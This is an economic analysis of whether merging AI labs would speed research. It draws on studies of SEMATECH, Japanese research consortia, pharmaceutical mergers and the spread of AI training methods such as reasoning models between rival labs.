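Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to measure SEMATECH's effect on its members' research spending. They collected accounts for 1970 to 1993 from 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members (Intel, Texas Instruments, AMD, National Semiconductor, Micron and LSI Logic), because others, such as IBM and AT&T, mainly did other things. The remaining 65 companies were the comparison group.

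A simple comparison would be misleading. Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' spending jumped from 7.4% to 11.3%. But part of that jump could have come from new, research-heavy companies entering the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore estimated an equation of this form:

R&D ÷ sales = a × SEMATECH membership + b × last year's R&D ÷ sales + company, year and age effects + error

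The company effects account for lasting differences between firms, and the year effects account for booms and slumps that hit everyone. The number *a* is then the change in members' research spending relative to what would be expected from their own past and the rest of the industry. Estimates of *a* ranged from −1.0 to −1.8 percentage points, depending on the period and how much weight large companies got. Irwin and Klenow used −1.4 to estimate what would have happened in 1991 without SEMATECH.

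| | Actual R&D in 1991 | Estimated R&D without SEMATECH | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six members | $2.2 billion (10.6% of sales) | $2.5 billion (12%) | 12% |
| All companies in the sample | $3.2 billion (10.3% of sales) | $3.5 billion (11.2%) | 9% |

The members' spending includes what they paid to SEMATECH, so the $300 million a year is a net saving.

Irwin and Klenow considered two reasons why companies might join SEMATECH. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, they join to fund research that each would otherwise leave to others because everyone benefits from it. Their total spending should then rise, by up to 1% of sales. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, they join to stop repeating each other's work. For example, if all fourteen companies would each have spent $5 million testing the same machine, SEMATECH could test it once, and they would learn as much for a total of $5 million instead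 of $70 million. The fall in members' spending fits the sharing hypothesis much better.

Even if all of the government's $100 million a year replaced research that members would have paid for themselves, it would explain only a third of the $300 million fall in their spending. The other $200 million must have come from removing duplication or doing less research.

A saving of this size is also believable given SEMATECH's budget. The six members paid in at most about $90 million a year, so to save $300 million overall, they would have had to cut their internal research by up to $390 million. That is about $65 million each, or a bit over a quarter of the $233 million SEMATECH spent in 1991.

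It is harder to show that members learned as much as before. Irwin and Klenow looked at the growth of output per worker, but it varied too much from year to year for them to draw a conclusion. They also asked all fourteen members how SEMATECH had affected their total research spending. Of the five that replied, two said it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient, and three said it had made no difference.

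Another problem is that the measure divides research spending by sales, so it falls when sales grow even if research spending doesn't change. Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose by 5 to 7% of sales relative to non-members, several times more than the research savings could explain, so something else was helping members in these years and may have raised their sales too. However, the finding on research spending held up when they left out Intel, and when they compared research spending with assets instead of sales.

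Flamm and Wang found more serious problems when they reran the analysis. The published table had swapped the results for sales and assets, and one estimate was off by a factor of about 100. Membership had almost no effect on research as a share of sales when every company counted equally, but it still lowered the share by about 1.5 percentage points when larger companies were given more weight. Many companies in the comparison group were also poor matches, since 12 of the 71 did not make or design chips.

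Flamm and Wang then dropped the poor matches, added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to lower spending by members, but with very wide margins of error. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' research spending "somewhat". So the $300 million figure is best treated as a rough guess, though SEMATECH probably did lower members' spending.

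For AI, even the original estimate implies a fairly small gain. If a merger let labs do the same research with 12% less compute, they could do about 14% more research with the compute they had. Labs' compute has recently grown fourfold a year, so that gain equals about five weeks of growth.

### Was it worth the money?

SEMATECH's members thought they benefited. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan estimated members' return on a sample of projects SEMATECH had finished by April 1993. According to Flamm and Wang, the estimate relied on what companies said the results were worth, although the companies had never tracked this consistently. Link, Teece and Finan counted a benefit as zero if a company wouldn't put a number on it, so they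 thought the true return was probably higher.

The best evidence that members valued SEMATECH is that they contributed more after government funding ended in 1996 than they had before. This shows that it was worth its fairly small dues, but a company can get good value from a consortium that makes little difference to how fast the industry advances.

American chipmakers regained much of the market share they had lost to Japan, but Irwin and Klenow were cautious about crediting SEMATECH. Other changes may have helped. The dollar had fallen sharply, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market was shifting from memory chips to microprocessors. The timing also casts doubt on SEMATECH's role, since the industry's profits began to recover in 1988 and SEMATECH had completed only nine projects by February 1991.

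Some evidence suggests that chips later improved faster. In 1992 SEMATECH made it a priority to shorten the time between new generations of technology. IBM's Michael Polcari told the symposium that the interval had recently fallen from three years to two. SEMATECH may have helped by planning the industry's next steps and getting equipment makers to prepare for them together. But nobody has separated its contribution from everything else pushing chipmakers to move faster, including competition.

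### Why some members left

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three had joined to develop processes for making more advanced chips, and complained that SEMATECH was now handing out cash to equipment suppliers.

Most smaller chipmakers never joined. The minimum payment of $1 million was 5% of sales for a company selling $20 million of chips a year, while a company selling $5 billion paid only 0.3% because payments were capped at $15 million. Small companies also found it hard to spare their best engineers for a year or more. GAO interviewed executives from ten non-members, who generally said they had gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research, though half thought it was helping the industry as a whole.

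SEMATECH at first tried to keep its results for its members. An equipment maker that developed a machine with its help could not sell that machine to non-members for a year. Suppliers objected because they needed customers worldwide, and in 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order first.

A company that disliked SEMATECH's direction could leave with two years' notice and spend its own money on the research it preferred. A lab absorbed into a merged AI project could not do this.

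### When cooperation increases research

In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin set out what is now economists' standard theory of joint research. Two companies sell the same product, and each does research to cut its costs. What one company learns can leak to the other. If one company's research lowers its own costs by $1 per item, its rival's costs fall by β dollars, where β is between 0 (nothing leaks) and 1 (everything does).

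The research helps the rival by lowering its costs, but hurts it by making its competitor stronger. In the basic model, a company's own costs affect its sales twice as much as its competitor's costs do. The overall effect on the rival is therefore proportional to

2β − 1

which is positive only if more than half of the benefit leaks. When the companies decide their research budgets separately, each ignores this effect. When they decide together, they take it into account. They do more research if β is above a half, because they count the help that each gives the other. If β is below a half, they do less, because much of the research was only winning customers from the other company.

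Irwin and Klenow (1994) found in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that a memory-chip company learned three times as much from making a chip itself as from another company making one. If that is a rough guide to how much knowledge leaked between chipmakers, β would be about a third, low enough for joint planning to reduce research. But they measured learning from production, and research results may leak more or less easily.

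Companies can also agree to share their results, which raises β. Flamm and Wang explain that if companies share everything and agree on how much to spend, the models predict more useful research than under any other arrangement. If they share everything but each sets its own spending, the models predict the least, because each waits for the others to pay, much as the rubber companies held back ideas they would have had to share. SEMATECH partly avoided this problem by fixing its members' dues.

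A merged AI project would share everything and have a single budget, which is the best case in these models. It would lose the motive to beat domestic rivals, but a government could make up for that by setting a large research budget. The models assume that a joint organisation does research as efficiently as separate companies do, which is one of the main points of disagreement about AI.

### What worked in Japan

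The founders of SEMATECH were partly copying Japan, whose government had organised joint research on advanced chips in the late 1970s. Many people in the US and Japan believed that this research had helped Japanese chipmakers catch up. Some later historians thought it had helped less. Japan largely stopped using the model for chips in the 1980s, but returned to it in the 1990s after seeing SEMATECH.

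Japan's government sponsored many other research consortia, so researchers can compare successful ones with unsuccessful ones. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara studied about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992 and had usable data. They counted the patents that members took out in each consortium's field before, during and after it, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that hadn't joined.

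Members' patenting rose more than non-members'. In the strictest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gain was only about 5%. Members may also have held back some discoveries. Before 1990, patents from joint research often belonged to the consortium. Members' lead in patenting shrank in the consortium's later years and grew again at about the time a typical consortium ended.

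Consortia did better when they focused on basic research and when their members worked on similar technologies, which Branstetter and Sakakibara measured by how closely the companies' past patents matched. Consortia of companies that sold competing products did somewhat worse, though the evidence for this was weaker.

Leading AI labs work on very similar technology, which suggests they could benefit from pooling their research. Their competition for customers would be a problem for a consortium but not for a full merger.

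SEMATECH brought together direct competitors and did mostly practical work. About 80% of its research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. Judging by Japan's experience, SEMATECH might have achieved more with basic research, but its members might have been less willing to pay for it.

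### How little they pooled

The six members in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent $2.2 billion on research in 1991, and their payments to SEMATECH came to only about 4% of that. They could choose the projects that were easiest to share, such as testing the machines they all bought. A merger of AI labs would pool everything, including work where the labs disagree about what to try or have built incompatible systems. The savings on that work could be proportionally much smaller, or integration costs could cancel them out.

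AI labs could also copy SEMATECH without merging, by jointly funding work they all need but don't compete on, such as making large clusters of chips more reliable. That might bring some of the easiest savings at little risk.

SEMATECH's members also had to keep improving their chips to avoid losing customers to each other. Any progress the industry made in those years came from both shared research and competition, so SEMATECH's record cannot show how fast chipmakers would have advanced as a single company.

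## Drug company mergers: what happens to research after firms combine

SEMATECH's members shared only a small part of their research, whereas drug companies have often merged completely. Drug companies also leave unusually good records. They patent most of their promising discoveries, and American regulators make them disclose how each drug is progressing through trials. Economists can therefore follow a single drug or scientist from one company to the next.

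Drug research has two stages. Scientists first look for compounds that might treat a disease, and companies usually apply to patent these compounds before testing them on people. Clinical trials then test whether a compound is safe and effective. Patents are a fair measure of the first stage, but they don't show how many good drugs reach patients. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025) criticises earlier research for relying on patents and says that research had mixed results. The first stage matters more for a comparison with AI because it is more like the search for better training methods.

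### Research after large mergers

*Mergers and innovation in big pharma* (Ornaghi, 2009) studied mergers between the largest drug makers from 1988 to 2004. The merged companies did worse than others that had looked about equally likely to merge. *Acquisitions, inventors' turnover, and innovation* (Ornaghi and Cassi, 2026) summarises the results as a 10–20% fall in patents and a 5–10% fall in research spending over three years.

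The total fall may have been larger. An earlier version of the study, Ornaghi's *Mergers and Innovation*, covers 27 mergers and gives a separate estimate for each year. Research spending grew 4 to 8 percentage points more slowly than at other companies in the year of the merger and in each of the next three. Adding up the four estimates gives

−0.051 − 0.038 − 0.060 − 0.076 = −0.225

These are changes in logarithms, so spending ended up about 20% lower than it would have been (e^−0.225 ≈ 0.80). The yearly estimates for patents vary widely, but they add up to a fall of about 40%. Patents per dollar of research also seemed to fall, though that could be due to chance.

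In *How mergers affect innovation*, Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale (2019) matched merged European drug companies with similar companies that hadn't merged. According to Ornaghi and Cassi, the study looked at 65 mergers between 1991 and 2007 and found that patents fell by 30% and research spending by about 20%.

They also found that patents and research spending at the merged companies' rivals fell by more than 20% within four years, according to Fierce Pharma's *It's official: pharma mergers hurt innovation*. These rivals had no teams or laboratories to combine. Stiebale told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Is industry consolidation stifling pharma innovation?* (2016), that ending duplicated research could in principle explain the decline at merged companies, but that the decline at rivals suggested weaker competition.

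Share prices support this explanation. A merger that creates a stronger innovator should hurt its rivals, while one that reduces competition should help them. In *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi found that merged companies later spent a smaller percentage of their sales on research when the merger had been better for rivals' share prices.

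Another possibility is that companies merge when their field is running out of good ideas, in which case their rivals would cut research too. A working-paper version of *How mergers affect innovation* tested for this using an instrumental variable, a factor that makes mergers more likely but should not otherwise affect research, and found similar results.

### Companies that were already in trouble

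Many drug companies merge from a weak position, as English Electric did when it joined ICL after losing heavily on its computers. *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries* (Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson, 2007) covers 383 companies from 1988 to 2001. Large companies tended to merge when patents on their drugs were about to expire and they had too few new drugs coming. Small companies often sold themselves because they were in financial trouble.

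Mergers look worse for research than they are when the companies would have cut it even without merging. If a company with expiring patents would have cut its research by 15% anyway, but merges and cuts it by 20%, the merger has reduced research by only about 6% from what it would otherwise have been (1 − 0.80/0.85).

Danzon and colleagues compared large merged companies with similar ones that hadn't merged, and found similar changes in research spending, sales and staff in both groups. Ornaghi objects that they began measuring a year after each merger, when managers might already have made their cuts. But his estimates show the largest falls in research spending in the second and third years after a merger, which Danzon and colleagues covered. The timing therefore can't explain the disagreement, and the choice of comparison companies probably matters more.

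Ornaghi has some evidence that weak research didn't cause the mergers he studied. Before merging, the companies spent about as much of their revenue on research as other companies did, and got about as many patents per dollar. But he also found that revenue and staff numbers fell after mergers, and accepts that expiring patents could have caused this. A company with falling revenue may cut research whether it merges or not, so some of the measured effect probably isn't due to merging.

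### Buying a rival's drug to stop it

In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) tracked about 16,000 individual drug projects instead of whole companies. Of these projects, 22% were acquired. In nearly a quarter of those cases, the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way.

A company that already sells a drug has less reason to finish developing a similar one. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a drug, and a small rival is developing a similar one that would earn $70 million a year, partly by taking the first drug's customers. If one company owned both drugs, it might earn $130 million a year, so the new drug would add only $30 million. If finishing the new drug costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, the small rival would finish it, but the larger company would not if it bought the rival.

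The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, accused Questcor of doing this. Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used to treat infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it.

In an average year, a drug project had a 19.9% chance of a recorded step forward. Acquisition lowered that chance by 2.0 percentage points, and by a further 3.7 points if the buyer had an overlapping drug or project. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3–7.4% of acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", made to end a competing project.

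Overlap reduced development where few competing drugs were on the market, and so there was more profit to protect, but it made no clear difference in more competitive markets. Purchases of overlapping projects clustered just below the deal size that would have triggered an FTC review. Among all acquisitions near that threshold, 1.8% of the drugs in deals just below it eventually reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those in deals just above it.

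The effect of overlap was even larger when the company being bought had only one drug, which left the buyer with nothing to choose between. This suggests the effect doesn't come from buyers keeping the best of several projects and dropping the rest.

### What happens to the researchers

Ornaghi and Cassi used European patents to reconstruct the careers of about 311,000 inventors, and examined 513 acquisitions of drug companies between 1988 and 2015. Inventors at the acquired companies were 7.6 to 17.5 percentage points more likely than similar inventors elsewhere to stop patenting, and 12.2 to 18.9 points more likely to move to another employer.

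After Glaxo bought Wellcome in the mid-1990s, it shut Wellcome's main British research site, which had 1,500 scientists and other staff. Several experts thought Glaxo had lost more talent than it expected.

To estimate the lost output, Ornaghi and Cassi matched each inventor with two others who had similar records but worked for companies that had not been bought. The table gives average patents per inventor, with the matched inventors' average in brackets.

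| After the acquisition, the inventor | 5 years before | First 3 years after | Next 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed and worked with the buyer's inventors | 4.62 | 2.94 (3.29) | 1.49 (1.25) |
| Stayed but did not work with them | 3.26 | 1.07 (2.72) | 0.59 (1.01) |
| Moved to another company | 3.39 | 0.75 (2.71) | 0.76 (1.01) |
| Stopped patenting | 4.12 | 0 (2.14) | 0 (0.93) |

Ornaghi and Cassi estimate an 11% loss in patents among all the inventors who stayed, but that is a share of their patents from both before and after the acquisition. Compared with matched inventors over the same period, those who stayed produced 30% fewer patents in the first three years after the acquisition and 4% fewer in the next two. Most of the disruption seems to have been temporary, at least for them.

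The comparison overstates some of the other losses. It matches inventors who moved with inventors who stayed in their jobs, so the gap includes the loss that ordinarily comes with changing employer. It also matches inventors who stopped patenting with inventors who all continued, although some of those who stopped would have done so without the merger.

The large apparent benefit of working with the buyer's staff is overstated, because the inventors who did so were already more productive, and an inventor with more patents has more chances to share one with a new colleague. Patents also don't show exactly when people changed jobs, so some inventors may have left before the acquisition.

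The buyers failed to keep the best people. Inventors in the top fifth for recent patents were normally 18 percentage points less likely than others to stop patenting, but in acquired companies this difference disappeared. In one set of estimates, an acquisition raised the chance of stopping by about 30 points for top inventors and 9 points for the rest. Top inventors were also slightly less likely than others to move to a new company in response to an acquisition.

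Other studies that Ornaghi and Cassi review mostly agree. Verginer and Riccaboni found 13.5% higher turnover and 35% fewer patents among inventors at acquired biotech companies, though Hussinger had earlier found that key inventors were more likely to stay. At American technology start-ups, employees who joined through an acquisition left more often than regular hires, and the difference was larger for senior and highly paid staff. They may have lost status in the new organisation, and they probably also had better offers elsewhere.

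### Acquisitions that helped

Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025), in *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, followed 1,345 diabetes drug projects between 1997 and 2017, 144 of which changed owner. On average, companies were more likely to abandon the projects they bought in early development, and those projects produced fewer new patents. The results were particularly poor when the buyer had no diabetes research of its own, but one group of acquisitions seemed to speed research up.

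When the buyer already sold a diabetes drug and was working on something very similar to the project it acquired, both companies' projects were more likely to survive and led to more new patents. Malek and colleagues counted two projects as very similar if they worked in the body in the same way and the wording of their patents was among the closest 5% of pairs. None of these buyers was a market leader, so they had less existing business to protect.

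This seems to contradict Ornaghi's working paper, which found that mergers between companies with more similar technology had worse results. But his equation has no separate term for the effect of merging, and companies that didn't merge count as having zero similarity. It would therefore link similarity with lower research even if every merger reduced research equally. Earlier studies he reviews had mixed results. Cassiman and colleagues found that research spending rose when the merging companies' technologies complemented each other and fell when they were substitutes. Ahuja and Katila, who studied the chemical industry, found that mergers had the best results at intermediate levels of similarity.

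Leading AI labs have similar technology and products, like the successful pairs in the diabetes study. But Malek and colleagues left out mergers between two large drug companies, which would be a closer comparison. Combining two whole research organisations is much harder than fitting one acquired project into an existing programme.

### How much would apply to AI

Government ownership would remove some of the reasons drug companies do less research after merging. A national AI project would have no reason to cancel one model to protect sales of another, and its research budget would not depend on commercial pressure.

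A merged AI project would still face disrupted teams, lost status and departures. It would also still cancel overlapping work, though for a different reason. The drug data suggest that companies mostly cancelled overlapping projects to protect profits, since overlap made no clear difference in competitive markets. Ending duplication would be one of the main purposes of a merged AI project, so it might cancel more. Ornaghi and Cassi cite an argument that merged drug companies often mistake useful alternatives for duplicates, and AI managers could do the same. The head of a merged project might also protect a favourite method to preserve their reputation.

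The published results allow some rough estimates of what would be left without the commercial causes. In the *Killer Acquisitions* data, 23% of acquired projects overlapped with the buyer's, so the average fall in the yearly chance of progress was about

2.0 + 0.23 × 3.7 ≈ 2.9 percentage points

Removing the overlap effect leaves 2.0 points, or about 10% of the usual chance.

The European study gives a similar answer. Merged companies' patents fell by 30%, while their rivals' fell by at least 20% without any integration. If weaker competition affected both groups equally, the merged companies' additional loss was at most about

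1 − 0.70/0.80 ≈ 12%

Patents per dollar are another guide, because a government could keep up research spending in a merged AI project. In the summary of Ornaghi's 2009 results, patents fell 10–20% and spending fell 5–10%, which implies that patents per dollar fell roughly 5–11%.

A reasonable guess is therefore that merging AI labs would cut research output by about a tenth, which is 40% to 70% of the effect in the drug studies, depending on the study. The loss could be close to zero, because some of the drug companies' research would have declined without a merger. The 2.0-point effect was also no longer statistically clear once Cunningham and colleagues separated out buyers with a different kind of drug for the same disease. Patents per dollar are an imprecise measure too, since most of the money goes to clinical trials. But the loss could also be larger, because merging five rival labs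 at once would probably be more disruptive than a typical drug acquisition.

If research output rises in proportion to compute, a lab could make up for a 10% loss with 11% more compute, which is about four weeks of growth at the recent rate of fourfold a year. If output rises only with the square root of compute, the lab would need 23% more, or about eight weeks of growth. Both periods are short compared with the eleven months the largest lab might gain from pooling the chips.

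The loss would probably be larger than average at first. If AI researchers took as long to recover as the drug inventors who stayed, the disruption would last about three years, which could be most of the time that matters if timelines are short. They would probably recover faster, because many AI experiments take days, while a new drug project can take years to produce a patent.

Departures could do more damage after an AI merger than in the drug industry. A scientist who left an acquired drug company could join a competitor and often produced more patents there. AI researchers would have no comparable American lab to join. Some would stay for that reason, but those who left would have much less chance of continuing the same work.

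## What rival labs already know about each other's methods

AI researchers often move between rival labs and take what they know with them. The more often they move and the faster methods spread, the less knowledge would be left for the labs to pool by merging. Reasoning models are a recent example of a method spreading between labs.

### The spread of reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning. Several rivals released their own reasoning models over the next five months.

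| Developer | First reasoning model | Release | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite (preview) | November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ (preview) | November 2024 | 2–3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 2025 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 |

Meta was slower. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, there was no reasoning version.

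OpenAI said little about how it trained o1, but it announced that reinforcement learning had worked and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. Other parts of the method were already public. In 2022, Google researchers showed that models solve more problems if they write out the intermediate steps. In February 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its full reasoning model, R1.

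Rivals still had to rediscover the rest, such as which problems to train on and how to keep a long run of reinforcement learning stable. Some had probably started this work before September. Epoch AI suggests that a new training run alone might take three months, although adding reasoning to an existing model can be quicker. Epoch also estimates that R1 needed a tenth of o1's training compute, but its figure for o1 is speculative.

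OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which made it harder for rivals to train their models on the reasoning itself. DeepSeek published R1's method and the model itself in January 2025, so others could copy both. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's outputs. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a maths test and 62.1% on hard science questions, compared with 97.3% and 71.5% for R1. Another, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on the science questions.

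The lag of two to five months counts only from the day OpenAI released the preview. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay the AI safety group Redwood Research published in May 2026, Buck says OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. He counts from November 2023, when an early version known as Q* already existed. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the method.

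Rivals released their reasoning models 12 to 15 months after OpenAI had its first results, including those ten months. A merged project could have shared the idea in late 2023. But OpenAI spent at least part of the ten months developing it, so the other labs' researchers would have received a promising early result rather than a finished method. The most advanced models would have improved sooner only if those researchers had helped finish the method faster.

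### How much of a model's performance comes from secrets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much companies' private methods matter. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and estimated an equation of this form:

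log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The period effect captures improvements that spread across the industry. The company effect captures how much better one developer's models do than others released in the same period with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

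Dividing an effect by the 0.79 for compute shows how much extra compute would have had the same result. The effect for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, was 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. With the unrounded compute figure of 0.789, this gives

10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5

So shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in about a year and a half.

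Company effects explain 14–18% of the variation in performance overall, and up to 34% in some samples limited to major developers. Compute explains 32% across all the models, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models.

Compute matters much more at the frontier, where it accounts for 80–90% of performance. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best model in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5, with extra compute contributing 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. Model-specific differences subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

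This suggests that most of the benefit of a merger would come from the labs' chips. The published coefficients imply that, among the five big American labs, xAI was roughly 13 times as efficient with compute as small developers, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9, Google 6 and Meta 5. Raising OpenAI's efficiency to xAI's level would have helped only as much as giving OpenAI 1.3 times as much compute. The margins of error are far larger than that difference, so the ranking is very unreliable.

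Two labs can also be equally efficient because each has an equally good trick that the other lacks. The study would then show no difference in efficiency between them, even though both would gain from sharing.

The equation could also miss temporary secrets. It includes one fixed advantage for each company over the whole period, so the effect of a method that a lab kept to itself for six months would mostly be counted in the remainder. Labs that merged would mainly be sharing secrets of this kind.

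Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for company and release period. Part of this gap is an artefact of measurement. A model specialised for programming may do badly on a general test, and a small model trained on a larger one's outputs looks more efficient than it is because the calculation leaves out the larger model's compute. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text written by OpenAI's models, so this omission probably also explains much of Microsoft's company effect, which made it look 60 times as efficient as small developers.

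If even part of the 41-fold spread is real, teams within one company get very different results despite having access to many of the same secrets. So a rival that received the company's recipe in a merger might not match the company's best results.

The study also relies mainly on one test, although a maths test gave similar results, with a larger shared gain of 11 times and a spread of 186 times. For large closed models, the compute figures are outside estimates, and any error in them changes a lab's apparent efficiency. If OpenAI used a third of the estimated compute, it was three times as efficient as it appears. The main pattern was the same without these models.

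Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models use for reasoning. This is the study's most important gap for this question, because it leaves out the biggest proprietary advance of the period. When they added the ten models back, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### How methods get out

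The most visible way rival labs learn about each other's methods is by hiring each other's staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Google lost two prominent researchers in one month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from people it was considering hiring. Meta's recruits from other labs also brought knowledge of their old employers' methods.

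Leaks are hard to prevent because a valuable idea can be very small. A researcher could give away the core of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in a casual conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts on AI and security for the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and the experts consistently ranked leaks through people as the top threat. Ideas also exist in code, documents, messages and many people's heads, so a lab can't lock them in one place as it can a model's parameters.

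The RAND study gives reasoning models as an example of an idea that rivals can easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no sign in the finished model. Methods could also leak through suppliers, some of which have access to a lab's information. According to Axios, the leading AI companies use the same cloud providers, buy each other's services and invest in one another.

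The big American labs publish much less than they used to, but papers from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies still spread methods to everyone. Publication can also reveal that several labs already had the same secret. According to Buck, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. Pooling that secret would have given the three labs nothing new, as was the case with many of the trade secrets that SEMATECH's members had been guarding.

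Companies can also train their models on a rival's outputs. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for a lab with little compute to keep up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 model. Epoch guesses that training on outputs can close much of a tenfold gap in compute, but not all of it. The outputs can pass on a model's abilities, but they don't reveal how the rival trained it.

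Epoch doubts that poorer labs can make up the rest by inventing better methods, because testing ideas takes a lot of compute and richer labs pay more for talent. Copying helps poorer labs less than it might because richer labs can copy their ideas too.

Large and complicated methods don't leak easily. The RAND study mentions whole training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can pass on in a conversation. A merger would give each team access to the others' pipelines, but this know-how would also be the hardest to combine.

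Strict security could also prevent a merged project from sharing what it had pooled. As the main protection, the RAND study recommends dividing knowledge so that few people know all of a secret. According to the study, the strictest security levels would change how organisations work. Aschenbrenner's plan in *Situational Awareness* includes "rigid information siloing", and he thinks that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. He accepts that security could slow research, for example by 10%, but thinks keeping secrets from China is worth the delay. If a researcher from one old lab needed clearance to read another's results, the merger might spread some methods no faster than gossip does now.

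### How many months of secrets are left

Buck estimates that joining a frontier lab would be about as useful to him as seeing everything semi-public about AI, including rumours, two and a half months early. The median estimate from lab employees he asked was similar. He has good contacts, so most outsiders would learn more by joining. But his estimate is only a loose guide to the value of training methods, because he was judging what would help make AI go well and considers algorithms the least important part of what insiders know.

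It can still give a sense of scale. The RAND study puts progress in algorithms at about threefold a year, measured by the compute saved. At that rate, methods that are two and a half months ahead are worth

3^(2.5/12) ≈ 1.26

times as much compute. For a lab that learned one rival's secrets, that equals about two months of growth in compute at the recent rate of fourfold a year. A lab that learned four rivals' secrets would gain up to 1.26⁴ ≈ 2.5 times, or eight months, if none of the secrets overlapped and all of them worked together. If every lab had the same secrets, it would gain nothing. The Chinchilla example suggests a lot of overlap, so two or three months seems more likely than eight.

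Aschenbrenner expected secrets to be worth far more. In 2024 he wrote that within a few years, the breakthroughs the labs were then working on would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He thought a few American labs would get far ahead. But he was thinking mainly of what China could gain by stealing several years of American progress. Rival American labs are much closer to each other in progress and have less to learn from one another.

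At the rate of progress he assumes, also about threefold a year, a lab would need two years to build a tenfold lead in methods. Released models show no gap that large. In their AI 2027 scenario, the forecasters at AI Futures expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead, but they later estimated its real lead at zero to two months. One of their readers objected that no company was in the lead any more, because each was ahead in different areas. If so, the companies may have more to learn from each other than a two-month lead suggests.

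Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder test because most come from companies with much less compute. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind the best closed models on average. Ihle (2026) finds a similar gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Even ten months is well short of two years, and part of that gap comes from having less compute. But many open models were trained on closed models' outputs, so their developers' own methods may be further behind than the models' scores suggest.

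Aschenbrenner could reply that the gaps are small because the secrets leaked, as he warned they would. His view that methods are valuable could then still be right, but the case for merging to share them would be weaker, since the labs would already have most of what they could learn from each other. Alternatively, labs with better methods may have less compute, so that the two advantages cancel out. A merger could then combine the best methods with the most chips and gain more than the small lead suggests.

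### Unreleased models

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. She writes that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, because they have struggled to make them safe enough to release.

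Rivals can't easily copy the knowledge in an unreleased model, because they can't train on its outputs and may not know what it can do. Its owner can still use it for research. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff found it noticeably better for many tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the previous one, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

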